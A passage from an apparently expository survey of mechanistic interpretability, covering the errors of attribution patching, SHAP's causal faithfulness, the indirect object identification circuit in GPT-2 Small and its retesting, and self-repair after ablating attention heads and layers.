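Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the gradient changes with the activation.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the patch. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Across three models, Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this local curvature and the curvature of the whole network, and a correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%. Their method adds the second term of the formula. It differentiates the gradient once more to get the product that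 the formula needs, so it never builds $H$. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of attention head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small. This head detects repeated names, which matters in the sentences about John and Mary. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The method estimates 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who followed up only the top 20 would miss it. Including the second term adds 0.230 to the estimate and moves the head up to 12th. The remaining 0.361 comes from terms that the correction leaves out.

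The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
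| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on names in two of the three models. In Pythia, the patch makes such a large change that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, even the five-step version leaves most of the error.

Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients along the path of the patch, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On the Gemma facts, its error was 40.6%, almost the same as that of the five-step correction. On the Pythia names, it was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Both methods should approach the true value, yet they have almost the same large error on the Gemma facts, so the reference measurements may be of a slightly different quantity. If so, the table overstates the error of attribution patching on facts, and the improvements on the name task are more reliable.

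Zhang and Wang suggest treating a large absolute ratio of the second term to the first as a warning sign. For head 4.11 the ratio is 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The threshold is therefore better for deciding which components to patch properly than for discarding estimates.

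Attribution patching has much smaller errors for the neuron activations that contribution scores use. The median error was 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B, compared with about 35% for the same neurons' inputs before the activation function. Attribution patching would therefore probably have been a fair method to compare against in the experiment with ten neurons, and it would have needed little compute. However, these figures come from patches between prompts, and zeroing can produce larger errors. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero.

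### Scores that agree with one another

When interventions are hard to run or interpret, researchers may trust a ranking because several methods produce similar ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether such agreement is a good reason to trust a ranking. SHAP is based on averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added.

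Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to explain a small classifier trained to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifier's inputs were learned features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then increased each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed.

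Across 116 features, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. All three correlations with the direction of the effect (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero. The methods share assumptions and explain the same classifier, so they can agree and still all be wrong about the language model.

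SHAP may still explain the classifier well, because its scores describe the classifier, while the interventions test GPT-2. A classifier can use a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses its next word, and this one was right on only 73.5% of reviews. The result does count against the common practice of explaining a classifier trained on a model's activations and then treating that as an explanation of the model.

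Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to know where a change of sentiment came from. When they inserted a sentiment word, SHAP separated the features that had changed from random ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted such a word, SHAP scored only 0.52, although GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

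One of Xie and Al-Moubayed's controls is directly relevant to using random neurons as a comparison. When they compared only the features active in a sentence, SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences predicted the effects of ablation better than scores calculated for each sentence, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.08. When they included inactive features, the per-sentence scores appeared to predict much better, at 0.35 compared with −0.22, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing and the per-sentence scores largely indicate which features are active.

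## A task studied many times: indirect object identification in GPT-2

The France study and its successor looked mainly at components near the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to trace one behaviour of GPT-2 Small from input to answer and to test their account of it. They call this account a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Because they published the exact heads and positions, other researchers have kept retesting the circuit.

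### The task

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). John is the subject and appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. The correct name's average probability was 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on the task. The lower figure may come from a stricter scoring rule that requires "Mary" to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary,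 rather than just a higher logit than "John".

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps.

### Path patching

Wang et al. (2022) worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that feed into the part they had just identified. To do this, they introduced path patching, a variant of activation patching that sends a change only along chosen paths.

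To test whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) affects where head 9.9 attends, we first run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". We then calculate the query that head 9.9 would form if head 8.6 had its output from the second prompt and every other head kept its original output. Finally, we run the original prompt with only that query changed, let everything after head 9.9 recompute, and record the change in the logit difference. Feed-forward layers between the two heads may also respond, so "direct" effects are slightly broader here than in McGrath and colleagues' usage.

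Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used direct logit attribution, without the final normalisation, to check what the first three heads write. The more one of these heads attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also simulated each head attending to a single name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This evidence supports the label "Name Mover" much better than a token list supports "capital", because it covers many names and includes a comparison with other heads.

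Repeating the search for the queries of the Name Movers, and then for the inputs of the heads found there, gave seven classes.

| Class of head | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Claimed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
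| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative Name Mover | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | "to" | Varies | Copies the name when the Name Movers are missing |

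The evidence is weaker for the early heads. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also did not analyze the feed-forward layers, so the circuit explains only the part that attention plays. Removing any one feed-forward layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

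To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The averages preserve information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name is repeated. The average logit difference is $F(M)$ for the whole model and $F(C)$ for the circuit.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.

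Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The reason for this test is that a model may have two parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing one route would be perfectly faithful, but if we removed that route from both, the circuit would fail and the model would not. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit fails this test in its strict form.

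Minimality requires every component $v$ to matter in some situation. There must be a set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every component reached at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.036. That is a lenient standard, because the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each component.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its gap from the model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simple circuit, the model did much better, which revealed the circuit's weakness. However, the two circuits did about equally badly in the search for the worst subsets.

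### What a list of top scores leaves out

Selecting only the heads with the highest positive contributions to "Mary" would identify the Name Movers but miss most of the mechanism. The S-Inhibition Heads change where other heads attend, an indirect effect that direct logit attribution isn't designed to measure. A method that does measure indirect effects can also miss them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that attribution patching applied to the connections between components gives these heads low scores and omits some of them when the circuit must be small.

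The negative heads are among the strongest direct influences on the answer, but a list of helpful components omits them because their scores are negative.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they removed all three Name Movers at once and saw the logit difference fall by just 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model to identify eight heads that had taken over. Before the removal, four of these resembled Name Movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Scores from the intact model would therefore be unlikely to have grouped them together. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network.

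### Negative heads as copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge, reducing the model's penalty when a confident prediction is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific account, based on a study of head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On an IOI prompt, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit even though "Mary" is the right answer.

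Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream predicted a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, the strongest match was the same token earlier in the text. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with token embeddings. This counts against the explanation that the head just matches similar vectors, which it could do because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

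They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, the reduced head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of the tokens it read. If $D$ is the average divergence between the model's original output probabilities and those after a change, the share of the head's effect explained is

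$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

On web text this was 76.9%, so most of the head's direct effect takes the form of copy suppression. This result doesn't let us predict how strongly the head will act, because the reduced head still uses the original attention weights. McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain when the suppression occurs or how strong it is.

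The account also explains part of the recovery after the Name Movers are removed. Suppose a negative head contributes −2 to the logit difference in the intact model. Without the Name Movers, it has less of a "Mary" prediction to suppress and might contribute −0.5, which makes up for 1.5 of the loss. McDougall and colleagues summed these changes across all later heads and attributed 39% of the total to the two negative heads.

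Backup heads work differently, by attending more to the name and copying it. Their trigger is less clear. Most of them barely reacted when McDougall and colleagues edited the part of their input that favours "Mary", so the Name Movers must influence them through information other than the strength of the "Mary" prediction in the stream.

Copy suppression is a better explanation than a "negative name mover" because it covers a head's behaviour on all kinds of text and explains an apparent mistake as a side effect of something useful. Copy suppression also appears in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best fit the attention pattern are among the three most negative on IOI prompts. McDougall and colleagues found weaker cases in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so this kind of compensation does not require dropout.

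### How firm the 87% is

The circuit's faithfulness depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the measurement procedure. They measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and a higher score means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does.

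| Change in procedure | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are specified |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of averages | Lower (*p* = 0.00001 for heads, not significant for connections) |
| Ignore the token positions named in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
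| Test "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change can make a large difference. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5, so the circuit recovers 98%. Calculated separately for each prompt, the percentages are 80% and 1,000%, which average to 540%. In the real data, a few prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the 87% average is a poor description of many individual prompts.

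Miller and colleagues find the result for connections the most worrying, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by removing whole heads. In the test that best matches their hypothesis, which removes connections at those positions, the circuit scores higher than the full model.

Some of the other choices have no correct answer because, as with single neurons, the choice of replacement value changes the question being tested. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes it, so a circuit tested that way would also have to account for why the model outputs a name at all.

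Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness scores can at least identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They altered the published circuit in many ways and judged each version by how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts when everything outside the circuit was replaced with activations from other prompts. The published version agreed with the model 99% of the time. When they compared it with the altered versions, a faithfulness score based on averages ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs, compared with 4.4% for a score based on activations from other prompts and 3.9% for one based on zeros. The score based on activations from other prompts has an advantage because it uses the same kind of replacement as the test that defines "better", but that can't be the whole explanation, since the score based on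 zeros had a similar error rate without this advantage.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced such percentages with formal tests, and the circuit failed all three of the strict ones. The first requires the circuit and the model to each do better than the other on about half the prompts. The second requires performance with the circuit removed to be statistically unrelated to that of the intact model. The third requires that removing any connection in the circuit do more damage than removing an irrelevant one, but Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections with little effect. This doesn't contradict the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of connections and allowed other heads to be removed first.

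A small but consistent difference is enough to fail the first test, so failing shows only that the circuit isn't an exact copy of the mechanism. In a less strict comparison, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuit is clearly not an arbitrary selection of connections, although a random circuit of that size will usually lack some connections the task needs.

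### When both names are repeated

If the model works by discarding the repeated name, it should have no basis for choosing when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it still chose correctly on about three quarters of the prompts, which the procedure doesn't explain.

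In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the circuit and the model on 200 such prompts of each type.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance drops as "Mary" is repeated, but the isolated circuit's performance hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues trace this difference to the ablation. The published circuit keeps the Duplicate Token Heads' output only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. The ablation replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The S-Inhibition Heads therefore receive a signal against "John" but never one against "Mary", which reveals the correct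 answer. In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

Nainani and colleagues also searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found reused every head of the original and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. The paper concludes that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, which the model seems to reuse with extra inputs. But the isolated circuit's success on these prompts is not evidence that the circuit generalises, because that success comes from the way they tested it.

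### The model's mistakes

Even on the original kind of prompt, the model occasionally chooses the wrong name. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 such mistakes in 100,000 prompts and checked whether the circuit makes them too. When the other heads were replaced with averages, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. A score computed over all prompts barely reflects this difference because mistakes are less than 1% of the total. Mistakes also tend to be close calls that any small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close, and the difference remained.

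They then searched for heads that would reproduce the mistakes when added back to the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on 225 new mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure gave at most 41.3% agreement on the mistakes. Shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, gave 20.4%. These controls make it unlikely that the 63 additions just make the circuit err more in general. However, this account of a rare failure needs more parts than the original circuit had.

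The object in the sentence contributed to some of the model's mistakes. On 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues supplied the added heads with information about a different object, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to". The circuit then chose the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So information about the object sometimes affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, although the procedure of finding and discarding a name doesn't involve objects. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters.

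### Which parts have held up

The roles assigned to the late heads have held up best. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the altered signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the original circuit, its Name Movers selected the wrong name on 120 of the 137 mistakes. The original account predicts this result because it holds that these heads copy whichever name the signal directs them to, even if it is the wrong one.

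Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that position matters more. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this "position" is really whether the repeated name came after the word "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John". To test this, the experimenters replaced the outputs of the attention layers that carry the signal with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra words between the two mentions of the subject, but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. The distinction was easy to miss in the original prompts because their templates join the names with "and", as in "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the office". A prompt such as "John met Mary at the store" would show what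 the heads do without "and".

There is less evidence that other models, or other tasks, use the same mechanism. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads acting directly on the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the IOI circuit with the one for a task about the colours of objects, where the inhibition and negative heads do not help. The inhibition heads produce a signal there, but it is spread over several colours, including the correct one.

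The boundary of the circuit has held up worst, since it depends on the ablation method used and leaves out heads that matter when the model fails. Researchers still use the published list of heads as a fixed reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for example, uses it to study apparent self-repair because the heads' roles were settled before the work began. The list is also so well known that it can no longer be used to test whether an AI system can discover a circuit for itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads from memory, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

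## When a high score and the effect of removal disagree

The three Name Mover Heads have some of the highest contribution scores in the IOI circuit, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference by only 5%. Either the scores overstate what these heads do or the 5% drop understates it. The two numbers aren't enough to tell which, because different mechanisms can produce the same disagreement.

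Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, but removing A leaves the final logit unchanged. One explanation is self-repair, as in the earlier two-component example, where a later component B adds 3 only when A is missing. Another is erasure, where B subtracts whatever A adds. McGrath and colleagues use both as toy models.

| | A adds | B adds | Final logit | B adds once A is gone | Final logit once A is gone |
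|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has a score of 3 and a total effect of zero in both rows. In the self-repair row, the score describes the intact model correctly because all the support for the answer comes from A. In the erasure row, A's contribution cancels out before the output, so the score is misleading unless the reader also looks at B.

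Real cases are often mixed. If A adds 3 to the logit and B subtracts 70% of what A adds, removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3. The change in B offsets 2.1 of the drop, and researchers count that as self-repair too.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt named a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he plays. For every attention and feed-forward layer, they calculated the score at the last position, and also the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. Both figures refer to the centred logit of the token to which the model assigned the highest probability.

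They expected the effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its score, because removal deletes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why the removal had less effect than the layer's score suggested, they compared every later layer's score before and after it. On a sample prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, but concede that the name isn't quite accurate because the total contribution still falls on average. Many of the later feed-forward layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and after the removal they lowered it less.

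McGrath and colleagues then added up these changes for every layer and prompt and compared the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. The relation was closest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not its size. The line would explain 100% of the variance even if later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss. A separate estimate is that later layers restore about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, so removing a layer with a score of 2 might lower the logit by only 0.6.

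The disagreement varies with depth. Removing an early layer has a large total effect even though the layer has almost no direct effect, while the last few layers have an almost entirely direct effect because few layers follow them. The kind of compensation also changes. After an early layer is removed, attention layers account for more of the compensation than feed-forward layers do. Compensation is most regular when layer 23 is removed, and almost all of it then comes from feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, with very little from other layers replacing the lost contribution.

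### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and the compensation might have been a reaction to that. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and used ordinary text from the Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

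where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they replace the head's output, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. The replacement comes from unrelated text, so the new direct effect is usually close to zero. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal costs 0.2. Its own contribution changes by −0.5 and the logit by −0.2, so the rest of the network has repaired −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the result would be −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda prefer to call downstream breakage.

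Over one million tokens, partial repair occurred for many of the heads in Pythia-1B, and results were similar in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The repair was most visible in the later layers, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. Repair can therefore occur without removing a whole layer or using prompts about facts.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M (layer 20, head 14), Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between the score and the effect of removal across 5,000 tokens, even though the head often had a substantial score. So if a head's average repair is 40%, we can't correct for it in a case study of a single prompt by taking 40% off the head's score.

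They also examined which neurons do the repairing. When they removed a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was gone, an effect they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But no neuron in Pythia-160M was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of "repair neurons" from one prompt would mostly not apply to the next.

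### Repair without any component

Even the heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. In Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer take the same input, so the output of a last-layer head goes to no other component, only to the final normalisation.

Write $S$ for the divisor of that normalisation on the original run and $S'$ for the divisor after the head's removal. For a head in this position, Rushing and Nanda derive

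$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term rescales the original logit, and the second rescales the lost contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, removing the head takes away a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.21. The divisor shrinks by only 2%, but this offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output. If the original logit were above 25.5, removing the head would *raise* it.

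Using a foil token reduces the problem because the first term then applies only to the difference between two logits. If the foil's logit is 12 and the head doesn't affect it, the difference changes by 0.02 × 3 − 0.51 = −0.45, close to the true direct effect. If the foil's logit were 10 below the target's, the change would be −0.31.

The ratio is usually above 1 because removing a head tends to shorten the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, 99% when it was replaced with its average, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

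Rushing and Nanda calculated the repair due to normalisation as a share of the head's *direct effect* and got an average of about 30%. People often misquote this as the share of self-repair that normalisation accounts for. They capped each token's share at 0 and 100% because tokens with tiny direct effects give absurd percentages, but the cap makes the average hard to interpret. Normalisation could offset about a third of every loss, or the whole loss on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect is real, and it shouldn't be used to support any stronger claim.

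### Switches and counterweights

Apart from normalisation, a later component may compensate for a removed one in two ways. It may become active only when the earlier component's contribution is missing, or it may have been counteracting that contribution all along. Removing the earlier component doesn't show which is happening, but halving its output can. The table uses a head that adds 3 to the answer's logit and whose removal lowers that logit by 0.9 in either case.

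| What the later component does | Answer's logit | With the head at half strength | With the head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Adds 2.1, but only when the head is missing | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports an experiment of this kind on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its partner. At each step, they measured the total effect of 81 later neurons and similar units on the verdict.

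For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the signal. For 52 of those, it rose as the signal weakened, as expected of a component that offsets changes in the signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at two intermediate steps, depending on the model. Components that responded only once the signal was gone would not have produced this pattern.

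The paper concludes that self-repair in general happens because components that were already opposing the answer oppose it less after the removal. The experiment supports this for the units it covered, but the experimenters chose units whose output vectors strongly favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong", so the sample is weak evidence of how common dormant backups are elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten IOI heads tested fit the same pattern and three did not. A downward slope also doesn't require a negative contribution. A head that adds 1 when the signal is strong and 2 when it is weak has the slope of a counterweight, though both contributions are positive.

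Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in these four models, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies intervened. Replacing one neuron's activation with its value on a similar statement barely changes the length of the residual-stream vector, while deleting a whole head may shorten it noticeably.

If counterweights are the usual mechanism, they partly explain why models repair themselves. Nobody deletes heads from a model in normal use, so spare heads would seem to be a waste. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training may occasionally break components and reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggested that each layer may refine a running guess at the answer, so that a later head does a job whenever earlier layers haven't done it. They give some evidence, including a head in GPT-2 Medium that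 contributes less when they feed its own output back into it, but they also note that some kinds of head don't seem to be repaired. A counterweight such as a copy suppression head needs no such explanation, since it is already useful on ordinary text.

### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair on IOI prompts in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed the heads that find and copy the correct name, and divided the result exactly:

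$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost through the removal, and $H$ is the loss that remains in the final logit difference. $R$ is the reduction in suppression by copy suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

When ten heads were removed from each model, repair fell from about 80% of the lost contribution in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest. This comparison is unfair because the ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model. A second test therefore set the damage at about 0.8 logits in every model and used 2,000 new prompts. It was repeated with some of the later heads held at their original outputs. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the contribution removed. A negative loss means that the model preferred the right name more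 strongly than before the removal.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed (logits) | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 68% | 103% | 120% |

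(In the 1.4B model, holding the heads also reduced the contribution removed to 0.71 logits, and its last two percentages are shares of that figure.)

The three smaller models repaired more than 100% of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired between 32% and 46%. This looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, but with only one training run per size, we can't tell whether the drop would recur.

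Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to small models having more suppression to release. Copy suppression heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. This explanation fits the two ends of the range better than the middle. In the 1B and 1.4B models, suppression barely weakened, and other attention heads accounted for nearly all the repair. The step between 1.4B and 2.8B comes mostly from those other heads, whose net response fell from 0.75 to 0.09 logits.

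In the 1B row, one backup head supplied most of the response, but holding it at its original output raised the loss by only 0.10 logits. Holding the suppression heads as well raised it by another 0.94 logits. Apparently either the backup head or the suppression heads can do most of the repair when the other is held fixed, so a researcher who held only one fixed at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

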